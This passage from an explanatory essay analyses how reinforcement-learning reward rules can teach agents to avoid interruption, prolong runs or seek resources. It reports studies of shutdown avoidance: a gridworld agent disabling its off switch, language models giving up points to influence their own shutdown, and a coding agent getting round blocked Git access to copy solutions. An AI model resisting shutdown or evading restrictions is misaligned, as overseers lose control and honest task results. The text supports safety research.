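If an operator forces a robot to stop in the next state, Sarsa uses the value of stopping, so it learns low values for places where operators intervene. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, whether or not the robot was allowed to take it.

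Orseau and Armstrong give an example with γ = 0.5. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by moving to a second state, where an operator may force it to go back for a reward of 0. Without interruptions, moving to the second state is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, the value of moving falls to 1.75 or less, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account will stay in the first state. They prove that Q-learning still learns the values without interruptions, while Sarsa learns to avoid the operator. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change to its target, which after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

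The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't happen every time, at least early on. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that search for a policy directly, such as the policy gradient methods used to train language models, can be made safe in the same way.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested this question in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In an episode of at most 100 steps, an agent on a small grid earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route passes over a tile that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A button off the route disables the tile. Without an interruption, the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and returns 38, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026).

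An agent held on the tile keeps losing 1 per step and finishes with −100. The direct route therefore averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, and the button is worth 67 points. Scoring interrupted episodes differently changes the incentive:

- If the interruption ended the episode at once, with no further penalties, the direct route would average at most 21. This is still well below 38, so the agent would still gain by pressing the button.
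- If the researchers left interrupted episodes out, the direct route would average 42, and pressing the button would waste 4 points.

In the first case, an agent can learn to avoid interruptions even without a penalty for them, because being interrupted takes away its chance to reach the goal. The second case corresponds to the safety score that Leike and colleagues hid from the agent. That score counts only the reward from uninterrupted episodes.

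*AI Safety Gridworlds* reports results for two agents, each trained for a million steps. A2C, a policy gradient method with a critic, learned to press the button that disables the interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, but only after a small change to the code. When the interruption tile overrode Rainbow's choice to go left, Rainbow had to learn from the action that was carried out instead of the one it had chosen. Otherwise it would have learned that going left sometimes fails, which would have made the interruption part of the task again.

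An agent doesn't need a concept of an off switch to learn such behaviour. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a robot exploring its surroundings could lock a door by chance, keeping the human operator out and getting a longer trial with more reward. It proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it seems to keep working and earning reward. Like bootstrapping, this replaces the reward the agent would have lost to the interruption, but it uses simulated rewards instead of an estimate.

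*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its algorithm's objective. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference between their agents came from whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or a different one (off-policy, like Q-learning), but one on-policy version of Sarsa also ends up ignoring interruptions. Algorithms that select policies purely by the total reward they collect have an incentive to avoid interruptions that reduce it. GRPO scores whole attempts by the reward they earned, so it seems closer to these algorithms than to Q-learning. The drawback of ignoring interruptions is that the agent also won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

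Language models have also taken the off-switch test, without any training on it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the grid as text, with no description of the rewards, and limited each episode to 50 steps. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored an almost perfect 41.27 for safety. In its reasoning, it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, and when the tile stopped it, it concluded that it had picked up the item. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46, but because each step subtracts 1, an agent that hardly ever reached the goal would be expected to score about the same with or without the button. Neither score is much evidence of a model's attitude to being stopped.

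### Language-model runs that hit a limit

GRPO has no critic, so when a language model's run is cut off, developers have no V(s′) to use in place of the missing reward and need another rule. Some systems pause a long run and resume it later, which postpones the problem. The table applies four possible rules to the cleanup script that stops one run in 20, when the rest of the task is worth 0.6 in reward and protecting the run lowers the reward by 0.01.

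| Treatment of a stopped run | Average after protecting | Average after carrying on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0, like a failed repair | 0.59 | 0.57 | +0.02 |
| Scored −1, worse than a failed repair | 0.59 | 0.52 | +0.07 |
| Credited with the estimated 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Left out of the update | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 |

The first two rules reward the agent for protecting its run, and the last two discourage it. But the agent can evade the script, whereas most cut-offs in training come from a limit on tokens, steps or time that an agent normally can't change, so it can only finish sooner.

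*DAPO*, a system for training a language model in mathematics, illustrates the main options. It scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, and it cuts responses off at 20,480 tokens. The default was to penalize cut-off responses too. *DAPO* describes this as a source of noise, because sound reasoning could score badly just for being long. It first tried "overlong filtering", which leaves cut-off responses out of the update. This raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 36%.

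They also introduced a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the limit, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Because each additional token in that range lowers the reward, training discourages the model from prolonging its current run.

Scoring cut-off runs as failures also teaches an agent to end its runs earlier. Suppose a coding agent has a patch that will probably pass and could either submit it or run more checks. If it might reach the step limit while checking, the expected reward for continuing falls and submitting becomes relatively more attractive. The penalty for being cut off would teach the agent to prolong its run only if some action could extend the limit, such as editing the file that sets its time allowance.

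DeepSWE, a coding agent that the Agentica project and Together AI released in 2025, extended DAPO's filter to agents. Its "compact filtering" leaves out runs that reach the maximum context length (the amount of text the model can read), use up their steps or time out. The developers were concerned about runs that succeed by accident. An agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps and then take aimless steps until it is cut off. If the tests still pass, rewarding the run would reinforce the aimless steps too. With the filter, the agent earns reward only for patches it deliberately submits.

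Leaving runs out has side effects, some of which depend on when the software calculates the group average. Take eight attempts, of which three pass, two fail and three hit the limit. There are two ways to apply the filter:

- The software removes the cut-off runs first. The average of the other five is 0.6, and their advantages are +0.82 for each pass and −1.22 for each failure. These sum to zero, so an action that all five have in common gets no net push.
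- The software calculates the average over all eight, counting cut-off runs as 0, and then removes them. The remaining runs keep advantages of +1.29 and −0.77, which sum to about +2.3. Training then strengthens whatever the finished runs have in common, including the fact that they finished.

In the second version the cut-off runs still count against the agent indirectly, even though they have no direct effect on the update.

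The first version has a different problem in that it can favor approaches that usually don't finish. Suppose a quick approach always finishes and passes half the time, while a thorough one finishes in only 30% of attempts but passes 80% of those. The thorough approach succeeds in only 24% of all attempts, but training would make it more common because it has the higher pass rate among finished runs. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias, and this is one form it could take. The agent learns to act as though the limit didn't exist, much as the bootstrapping agent headed for a corner it couldn't reach.

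Crashes are harder to classify, because the agent may have caused them. If a coding agent starts a program that uses up all the memory, and the crash scores 0, training discourages it from starting such programs. This does reward the agent for keeping its current run going, in a way most developers would want. If the crash came from a faulty server, the same score adds only noise. A filter that removes every crashed run avoids the noise, but the agent learns nothing from the crashes it caused.

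The general claim that being stopped is seldom penalized is too strong. Hitting a token limit is a form of shutdown, since something other than completing the task stops the agent, and a punitive score for this was the default in *DAPO*. The pass-or-fail rule in *SWE-World* would also give 0 to a run that ended without a patch, unless the developers filtered it out. It is more defensible to say that these penalties are mostly for reaching limits the agent can't move, so they give it no reason to resist being stopped. However, two published training methods are too few to show how common each rule is, and neither involves a person deciding to stop the agent partway through.

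### Agents that end their own episodes

An agent that stays within its limits usually ends the episode itself. The coding agent submits its patch, and a model answering a mathematics question produces a marker that closes its response. When the answer is right, the update makes this final action more likely along with the rest, so reinforcement learning regularly rewards language models for ending their current run.

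Training a coding agent to submit its work is not the same as training it to accept shutdown. When the agent submits, it has done all it was going to do, so it gives up no further reward by stopping. If a person shuts it down halfway through a repair, it loses the reward it could still have earned. An agent could learn to submit promptly on thousands of tasks without ever being interrupted in this way.

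## Environments in which staying on does pay

In many older training tasks, unlike the coding task, an agent earns more reward the longer it keeps going. In some arcade games it keeps scoring as long as its character survives, and a simulated robot often earns reward for every step until it falls. Training in such tasks regularly reinforces actions that prolong the current run.

### Survival bonuses

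Hopper, the one-legged robot from the experiments on time limits, is a standard example. In the usual version of the task, the robot earns a survival bonus of 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Falling terminates the episode, and a time limit truncates it after 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still collects about 1,000 points, while one that leaps forward and falls at step 100 collects 100 plus its reward for speed. This task meets all three requirements for reinforcing self-continuity because, early in training, the robot falls sooner in some attempts than in others, its own movements determine when it falls, and each extra step earns reward.

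The way developers write a reward can also add a survival bonus. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk with little effort. They used the reward 1 − f instead of the more obvious −f, where *f* is the effort in one step on a scale from 0 to 1. Both rewards rank any two steps in the same order, but under −f the walker could get the best possible total by ending its run at once, since an ended run takes no effort. Under 1 − f, every further step adds to the total unless the effort is at its maximum.

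They prove exactly what such a constant does. If κ is added to every reward, the average discounted reward changes as follows:

new average = old average + κ · (probability that the run is still going at a random step)

When a step is drawn at random, each step is γ times as likely as the one before it, where γ is the discount factor. In Milosevic and colleagues' method, the calculation can treat a run as over when the walker exceeds a limit, such as one on the force in a joint, even though the simulated body keeps moving. The constant 1 already gave the walker an incentive to stay within those limits, so they could train it without tuning a separate weight on survival.

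### The sign of the reward

Suppose developers add 1 to the reward for every step of some task. If every episode lasts 100 steps, all policies gain 100 and nothing changes, because training only compares returns. If the agent can end the episode at step 20 or let it run to step 100, ending early gains 20 and continuing gains 100, a difference of 80. Subtracting 1 per step does the opposite, making the early ending 80 points better. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference shrinks to about 45 but keeps the same sign.

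The earlier formula for the expected push on an action needs one more term. If protecting the run leads to N₁ further steps on average and carrying on leads to N₀, a bonus of κ per step makes the push:

q(1 − q)·[(R₁ − R₀) + κ·(N₁ − N₀)]

Comparing attempts within a group doesn't remove the effect of a per-step bonus. If the only reward is a bonus of 1 per step, and four attempts end at step 20 and four at step 100, the group's average reward is 60 and the standard deviation is 40. GRPO then gives every action in the long attempts an advantage of +1 and every action in the short ones −1.

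A survival bonus can also outweigh the reward for finishing the task. Suppose finishing the task earns 50 and ends the episode at step 20, while an agent that never finishes can idle until step 100.

| Added to each step | Return for finishing | Return for idling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | Finish |
| +0.5 | 60 | 50 | Finish |
| +1 | 70 | 100 | Idle |
| −1 | 30 | −100 | Finish |

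Idling becomes better once the bonus exceeds 0.625 per step, which is the 50 points for the job divided by the 80 extra steps.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove the general point for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The agent dies when the environment stops sending it observations, after which it can take no more actions. They show that dying is equivalent to entering a state the agent can never leave, where every reward is 0. The reward is 0 because a dead agent collects nothing, so nobody has to choose that value.

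Two of their theorems describe what the agent does when an action would kill it immediately and with certainty:

- Theorem 7: if rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take the action.
- Theorem 8: if rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available.

Both proofs start from the fact that certain death has a value of 0. With non-negative rewards, no action is worth less than 0, and Martin and colleagues exclude situations in which every action is worth exactly 0. At least one other action must therefore have a positive value, and the agent prefers it to death. With negative rewards, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so death is the best option. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, although the differences between rewards stay the same.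 When rewards have mixed signs, neither theorem applies, and the choice depends on whether the agent expects its future rewards to add up to more or less than 0.

Developers can remove this effect by assigning a reward to the ended state and adding the same constant to it as to every other reward. In the example with 20 and 100 steps, the agent would receive 1 for each of the 80 steps after it had stopped, so both choices would gain 100.

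Martin and colleagues also study an agent that has to learn about its environment during a single life. Such an agent becomes more and more confident that it is safe, however dangerous the environment is, because it never observes its own death. Episodic training avoids this problem because the weights persist after each run and the algorithm learns from a fatal attempt as it does from any other. This is how a robot can learn not to fall after falling thousands of times.

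One tentative proposal is to use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent will shut down immediately if it can. It would therefore be useful only while it was unable to shut itself down.

An ending can also spare an agent a loss, even in a task where most rewards are positive. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that have to stop when a budget runs out. Its example is an AI assistant whose user leaves when their accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer gains 10 points of satisfaction 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of +7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise,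 for an average of +4.5.

Suppose the user has 10 points left and the assistant has one answer left to give. The assistant can't lose more than those 10 points, so its average outcomes are +8 for the moderate answer and +9 for the detailed one. It picks the detailed answer, and the user bears the rest of the loss if it goes wrong. When many rounds remain, the assistant also has future reward to lose, which pushes it towards options that keep the conversation going. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the same objective can make an agent cautious or reckless, depending on its budget and the time left. Rewarding survival therefore doesn't always produce careful behaviour.

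### Survival bias in imitation learning

Sometimes nobody writes the reward at all. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a given step came from the expert and not from the agent, and the agent earns more reward the more its steps resemble the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that two common ways of turning *D* into a reward have opposite side effects:

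- The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus. It works well for tasks in which the agent has to stay upright, but elsewhere the agent may move in loops near the expert's path and put off finishing.
- The reward log(D) is never positive, so it acts as a penalty for every step. The agent tends to end the episode early, even if the expert kept going.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

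Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An imitator could instead go from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. The discriminator gives the step back a reward of about 0, because the expert never took it. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps on both routes, so D = 0.5 and the reward is about 0.30 (with logarithms to base 10). The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the imitator's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is about 0.477. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

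- Direct route: 0.30 + 0.99·0.477 ≈ 0.77
- Route with a loop: 0.30 + 0 + 0.98·0.30 + 0.97·0.477 ≈ 1.06

The imitator earns more reward by going round once than by doing what the expert did. The direct route would yield more only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were below about 0.01.

A third formula, log(D) − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it is also biased early in training. The discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and the agent often learns to avoid them by ending its episodes early.

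Kostrikov and colleagues propose correcting this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing it at 0. If the expert's recordings end at a goal, the discriminator learns to classify the finished state as expert-like, so the agent earns reward for finishing. It doesn't classify having fallen over as expert-like if the expert never falls. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* notes a weakness of this correction in tasks that can end in several ways, only some of which count as success.

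The sign of the reward also makes experiments harder to interpret. Kostrikov and colleagues note that an agent can often solve a balancing task as long as its reward is strictly positive, whatever the discriminator has learned. Its success may show only that training rewarded it for staying up. Similarly, an observer might think such an agent was circling near a goal because it was reluctant to stop, when the cause was the logarithm used to define its reward.

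### A button that delays shutdown

In Hopper the agent prolongs its run by doing the task well. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent an action whose only effect is to lengthen the run. The agent moves around a small grid and collects coins of different values. In the main example the run ends after 4 steps, unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. In a short run it can collect at best a coin worth 2, but in a long run it can reach one worth 3.

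Default agents, which were rewarded only with the value of each coin, learned to press the button almost every time, as the formula for the expected push predicts. Without the button, the run always ended at step 4, and the extra time let the agents reach a better coin. The agents started out moving at random, so they pressed the button in some attempts and not in others.

They aimed to train agents with no preference about how long they run, and they score agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between run lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the coin value the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. An agent that skips the button and takes the coin worth 2 is therefore as useful, on this measure,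 as one that presses it and takes the coin worth 3.

They don't want an agent that always avoids the button, because such an agent would prefer short runs. A capable agent with that preference might try to hasten its own shutdown, for example by misbehaving on purpose.

#### How DReST works

The method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), places the agent in the same grid many times in a row and pays it less for choosing a run length it has already chosen often. For a coin of value *c* in the *i*-th run of a series, the reward is:

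λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m)

Here *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current run length in this series, *k* is the number of run lengths available, and *m* is the highest total coin value it could collect in a run of that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.9. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same before the discount.

In a series of two runs, an agent that collects the best coins each time earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns about 0.95 if it repeats the first run's length and about 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always presses the button therefore earns about 1.95 in total. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it has no memory of the first run, but if it presses the button half the time, it averages slightly over 2. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run,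 the best policies for this reward score as high as possible on both neutrality and usefulness. This works only because the rewards in one run depend on choices made in earlier ones, so the whole series is closer to an episode in the usual sense than any single run is.

After 131,072 runs, the DReST agents had an average neutrality of 0.99, compared with 0.20 for default agents, which corresponds to choosing the same length about 97% of the time. The DReST agents' usefulness was 0.90, compared with 0.94 for default agents. Developers may not know *m*, so the team also tested a grid without that correction. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, which means that agents chose the less common length at least about 11% of the time.

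#### Larger grids and language models

These agents stored a separate policy for every situation in one grid, so the experiment couldn't show whether neutrality carries over to new grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two common policy gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C. The DReST agents scored roughly 0.75 on both measures in the new grids. They scored 11% higher on usefulness than default agents under PPO and 18% higher under A2C. The default agents did better on the grids they had trained on, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting partly at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

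A later write-up of the same project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt described a task and offered a good and a bad option for both a short and a long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long options a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. After DReST training, both models gave them a probability within about 1 percentage point of 50% and almost never chose a bad option.

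A harder test let the models give up points to influence their own shutdown, an option the training prompts had never offered. For example, suppose that an agent has an even chance of a short run worth 2 points and a long run worth 10, for an average of 6. By interfering, it can raise the chance of a long run to 90%, but it loses 1 point either way. Its average rises to 8.2, even though it scores lower at each length. An agent that maximizes its expected score will interfere, but a neutral agent treats the probabilities of the two lengths as fixed, so it counts only the lost point and has no reason to interfere.

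| Model | Average probability of interfering | Prompts on which interfering was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

Interfering always raised the expected score in this test, so a model that only maximized its expected score would have interfered every time. The scores before training therefore don't indicate that the models valued their own operation.

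On the control prompts, Qwen behaved largely as the theory predicts. It was close to indifferent when influencing its shutdown made no difference to its score, and it favoured influence when this improved its score for each run length. Llama became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so improved its score for each run length, so it seems to have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone". That might be safer, but the reward wasn't designed to train it.

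### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents give up performance. He compares them to a person who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best within each run length but ignores that it could choose a longer run. Thorstad argues that it often should choose a longer run when doing so would let it do more good.

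In the example grid that Cullen and colleagues use, a short run yields a coin worth 2 and a long run yields one worth 4. A default agent collects 4 and a neutral agent averages 3, so the neutral agent loses 1. Thorstad notes that this loss has no upper limit, since the coin in the long run could be worth any amount. If it were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and lose 49. The neutral agent can't lose more than half of what the default agent collects when there are only two run lengths, but it could lose a much larger share if there were many lengths and only the longest run was worth anything.

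Cullen and colleagues had already conceded that total coins would fit the ordinary idea of usefulness better, as Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote. Both research teams chose the other measure because an agent can maximize total coins in these grids only by reliably choosing the longer run. They think a capable agent that reliably prefers longer runs might resist shutdown, so they accept a lower total in order to remove that preference.

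Thornley and colleagues also argue that a neutral agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown in the real world. Resisting usually uses up resources, such as effort that could have gone into the task, and an agent that doesn't care how long it runs has no reason to spend them. Similarly, someone happy to decide by coin toss has no reason to pay for a biased coin. They call this argument somewhat speculative, and it covers only the agent's own run. According to a reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a neutral agent might still create other agents if doing so looked worthwhile for every run length, though exact copies would also be neutral.

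Thornley and colleagues report a small "shutdownability tax", meaning that DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as default agents did. Thorstad's tax is the reward that a trained agent forgoes by not extending its run. The experiments support the first claim and don't contradict Thorstad's. Whether his tax matters depends on who should decide how long an agent runs. A neutral agent loses little if the developer sets the limit and can extend it. But if the agent is supposed to secure more time for itself when a job needs it, neutrality removes a behaviour the developer wanted.

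### Tasks with a single reward for completion

Hopper, the looping imitator and the coin grids all let the agent influence when its run ends, and all reward it for the extra time. A task that gives a single reward for a finished result doesn't reward extra time once the result is in. A coding agent whose patch passes the tests earns 1 whether it submitted the patch after 20 steps or after 100. The reward has no per-step term κ, so the extra 80 steps add nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success that comes 80 steps later is worth less than half as much at the start of the run.

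More time can help an agent before the result is in, because it may need that time to find a working repair. But an agent that keeps running without submitting can lose reward. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran out of tokens or turns in about 20% of its training runs. Those runs earned 0 even when the agent had made progress, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The developers responded by forcing a submission when the agent reached the limit, so that the tests could score whatever patch existed, and by adjusting the reward according to why the run had stopped.

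Other developers reward language models for finishing sooner. The method in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) rewards correct answers more the shorter they are and gives wrong answers no length-based reward. This is close to a negative survival bonus, except that a model can't earn the extra reward by giving up early. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents to research questions through many rounds of searching. It bases its updates on one final reward per attempt, adjusted so that successful agents can finish early while others continue their research. Until they find the answer, these agents can have a reason to keep the current run going, and that reason is stronger when failures along the way are preventable.

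## Why resources and information pay more often

A research agent's score depends on what it learns as well as how long it keeps going. The three requirements for reinforcing self-continuity (variation between rollouts, control by the agent and a gain in reward) also apply to other means of earning reward, such as acquiring information or resources. Information here is anything the agent observes that could change what it does next, and a resource is anything it can obtain and then spend or control, like keys, money or computing capacity. Acquiring information meets all three requirements in most tasks that involve tools, but acquiring resources meets them only where something useful is scarce.

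### Reading the test before editing the code

Suppose the coding agent's repository already contains a test that fails because of the bug. The agent can read this test before changing anything, or it can start editing from the bug report alone. Its first guess about where the bug is will be wrong two times out of three, reading the test always corrects a wrong guess, and a patch in the right place passes 75% of the time. The agent then has a 75% chance of passing if it reads the test first and a 25% chance if it doesn't.

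If the model reads the test in four of a group's eight attempts, we would expect three of those four to pass and one of the other four. The group's average reward and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so GRPO gives each passing attempt an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt −1. The command that opens the test gets +1 three times and −1 once, so training makes it more likely. Editing straight away gets +1 once and −1 three times.

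These pass rates are invented, but reading the test would be worth reinforcing even if it helped much less. If the agent reads the test in only one attempt in a hundred, a gap of 50 percentage points is as large as its own standard error after about 80 attempts, and a gap of 10 points after about 2,400. Protecting the run from the cleanup script raised the pass rate by 2 points, and the equivalent figure was about 60,000 attempts.

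The expected gain from reading has the same form as the gain from protecting a run, p·W − c. Here *p* is the probability that the agent's first guess was wrong, *W* is the increase in reward from correcting it, and *c* is the reward lost by reading. In the example, *p* is 2/3 and *W* is 0.75, so the expected gain is 0.5 before subtracting *c*.

For protection, *p* was the probability of an interruption that the agent could avert. Developers have good reason to keep this close to zero, since interrupted runs waste computing time. But they can't usefully train on tasks in which the agent's first guess is always right, because a group of attempts with equal scores produces no update. They need tasks that the model sometimes fails. Some of those failures happen because the model can't write the repair, which more reading wouldn't fix, but others happen because it didn't know something it could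 have looked up.

During training, an agent may look for useful information beyond what its developers meant it to use. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a coding agent that obtained the official solution during reinforcement learning instead of working out its own. In some attempts it searched the project's Git history, a record of the code's versions, for the one containing the fix. In others it downloaded the project's source code from GitHub. The developers' efforts to restrict the agent to the problem statement and the files it had been given included disabling Git commands and hiding the folder that stores the history.

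Looking up the answer plausibly meets all three requirements, because the agent can choose whether to do it and a copied solution will almost certainly pass. The case also shows that the scoring rule rewards useful information whether or not the developers wanted the agent to have it. However, the report only describes behaviour seen during training and doesn't compare pass rates with and without the search. The model may already have learned from pretraining that a project's history often contains the fix, so the case doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from reward.

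### Three goals in five kinds of task

The table below applies the three requirements to five kinds of task. It is based on the author's analysis of how such tasks usually work, not on measurements. Each cell shows, in order, whether rollouts vary in the goal, whether the agent controls it, and whether it raises the score. "Staying on" means keeping the current run going, including by not giving up early. The simulated business is scored on its bank balance after a fixed number of days and closes early if it runs out of money.

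| Task | Staying on | Acquiring resources | Acquiring information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem without tools | Yes / up to a limit / until it has an answer | No / no / no | No / no / no |
| Repairing code with tools | Mostly early in training / up to a limit / until the patch is ready | Rarely / partly / rarely | Yes / yes / usually |
| Web research | Yes / up to a limit / until it has the answer | Rarely / rarely / rarely | Yes / yes / until it has the answer |
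| Survival game | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / often |
| Simulated business | If some runs go bankrupt / yes / yes | Yes / yes / yes | Yes / yes / often |

Information meets the requirements in every example except the maths problem, where the prompt contains everything the model will be told. Training may well reward the model for checking its working, but checking uses only information it already has.

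Acquiring resources is much less useful in the tasks on which developers train language models. A coding agent might occasionally need to install a missing library or free some memory, but its container normally holds what the repair requires. The agent does run short of its allotted tokens, steps and time. It can use these efficiently, but it usually can't get more, so acquiring them fails the second requirement. Of the five tasks, acquiring resources clearly helps only in the survival game and the simulated business, where staying on also helps most.

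Resources still have an advantage over staying on in those two tasks, because an agent can have more or less of them. Suppose eight attempts at running the business all last until the final day. Training can't reinforce staying on any further, because all eight attempts lasted equally long. But their bank balances will almost certainly differ, so the algorithm continues to strengthen the decisions that led to the larger ones. An agent that has learned to avoid bankruptcy can still nearly always make more money.

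The two goals are also hard to separate there. Food keeps a character alive in a survival game, and cash keeps a business open, so an agent that neglects either loses all the reward it could have earned later. Training then reinforces picking up food, which the agent could learn as a way of staying alive, as a way of scoring points, or as something to do whenever food is nearby. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to offer the agent food when it was of no use.

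### Keys and chests

Matthew Barnett suggested a test like this in 2019, with keys in place of food. Koch, Langosco and colleagues built and ran it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Ngo and colleagues cite the 2022 version of this experiment, which they describe as having boxes and keys. The agent moves through a maze that it sees on a screen, and each chest it opens uses up one key from its inventory. It gets no reward for the keys themselves.

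Koch and colleagues' standard training used PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, in a training maze with 4 keys and 8 chests, every key opens a chest, so an agent that leaves a key behind gives up a full reward. Training therefore favoured collecting every key. In a test maze with 8 keys and 4 chests, the last 4 keys are worth nothing. But the agent never encountered surplus keys in training, so no update made it more or less likely to pick them up, and its behaviour in the test had to come from generalization.

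Collecting surplus keys also loses the agent little reward. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of a chest opened afterwards by only about 5%. Koch and colleagues note that the detours reduce the agent's discounted return, and illustrate this with a graph in which the average return is much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. The graph doesn't show how many surplus keys the agent collected or how much reward it lost to each detour.

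The experiment doesn't establish what the agent had learned to value. The agent sometimes got distracted by the pictures of keys in its inventory, in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. An agent with a concept of keys as things to own shouldn't chase the ones it already has. This one may have learned something closer to "move towards anything that looks like a key".

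Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, without assuming that the network represents the goal anywhere. Another of their experiments supports this caution. They trained an agent in CoinRun, a game in which it runs to the right to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. The critic learned to assign the highest value to positions next to the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy took the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent reached it. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different substitutes for "get the coin".

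A general objection is that every agent contains parts like this. In a comment on a post by Alexander Turner (turntrout), the writer gwern points out that an agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. Muscles contract when a nerve fires, regardless of the movement's purpose, but nobody would call contraction a final goal of the person. The key-collecting agent differs because no other part of it stopped it from collecting keys once they became useless, whereas a person whose hand keeps reaching for keys can notice that the chests are all open and stop.

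Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, describe the goals that training left open as the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. When keys are scarce, an agent that values only opened chests would act nearly the same as one that also puts some value on keys, so both goals would be at least approximately in the set. Valuing only keys would not be, because it would give the agent no reason to visit a chest.

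Being in the set only means that the agent's behaviour in training didn't contradict a goal, though, and the set includes many goals that reward never favoured. The case for keys is stronger because training specifically rewarded picking them up. Koch and colleagues add that keys are correlated with the intended goal but less sparse. They say an agent is more likely to learn a substitute goal if it has this feature, or if it is simpler or easier to predict than the true reward.

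### How often the agent has to meet a useless key

If the key-collecting agent went wrong because it never met a surplus key in training, adding some mazes with surplus keys should help. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many it takes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They trained on mixtures containing between one test-like maze in 100,000 and one in ten, then measured average returns on 256 test mazes over 512 steps.

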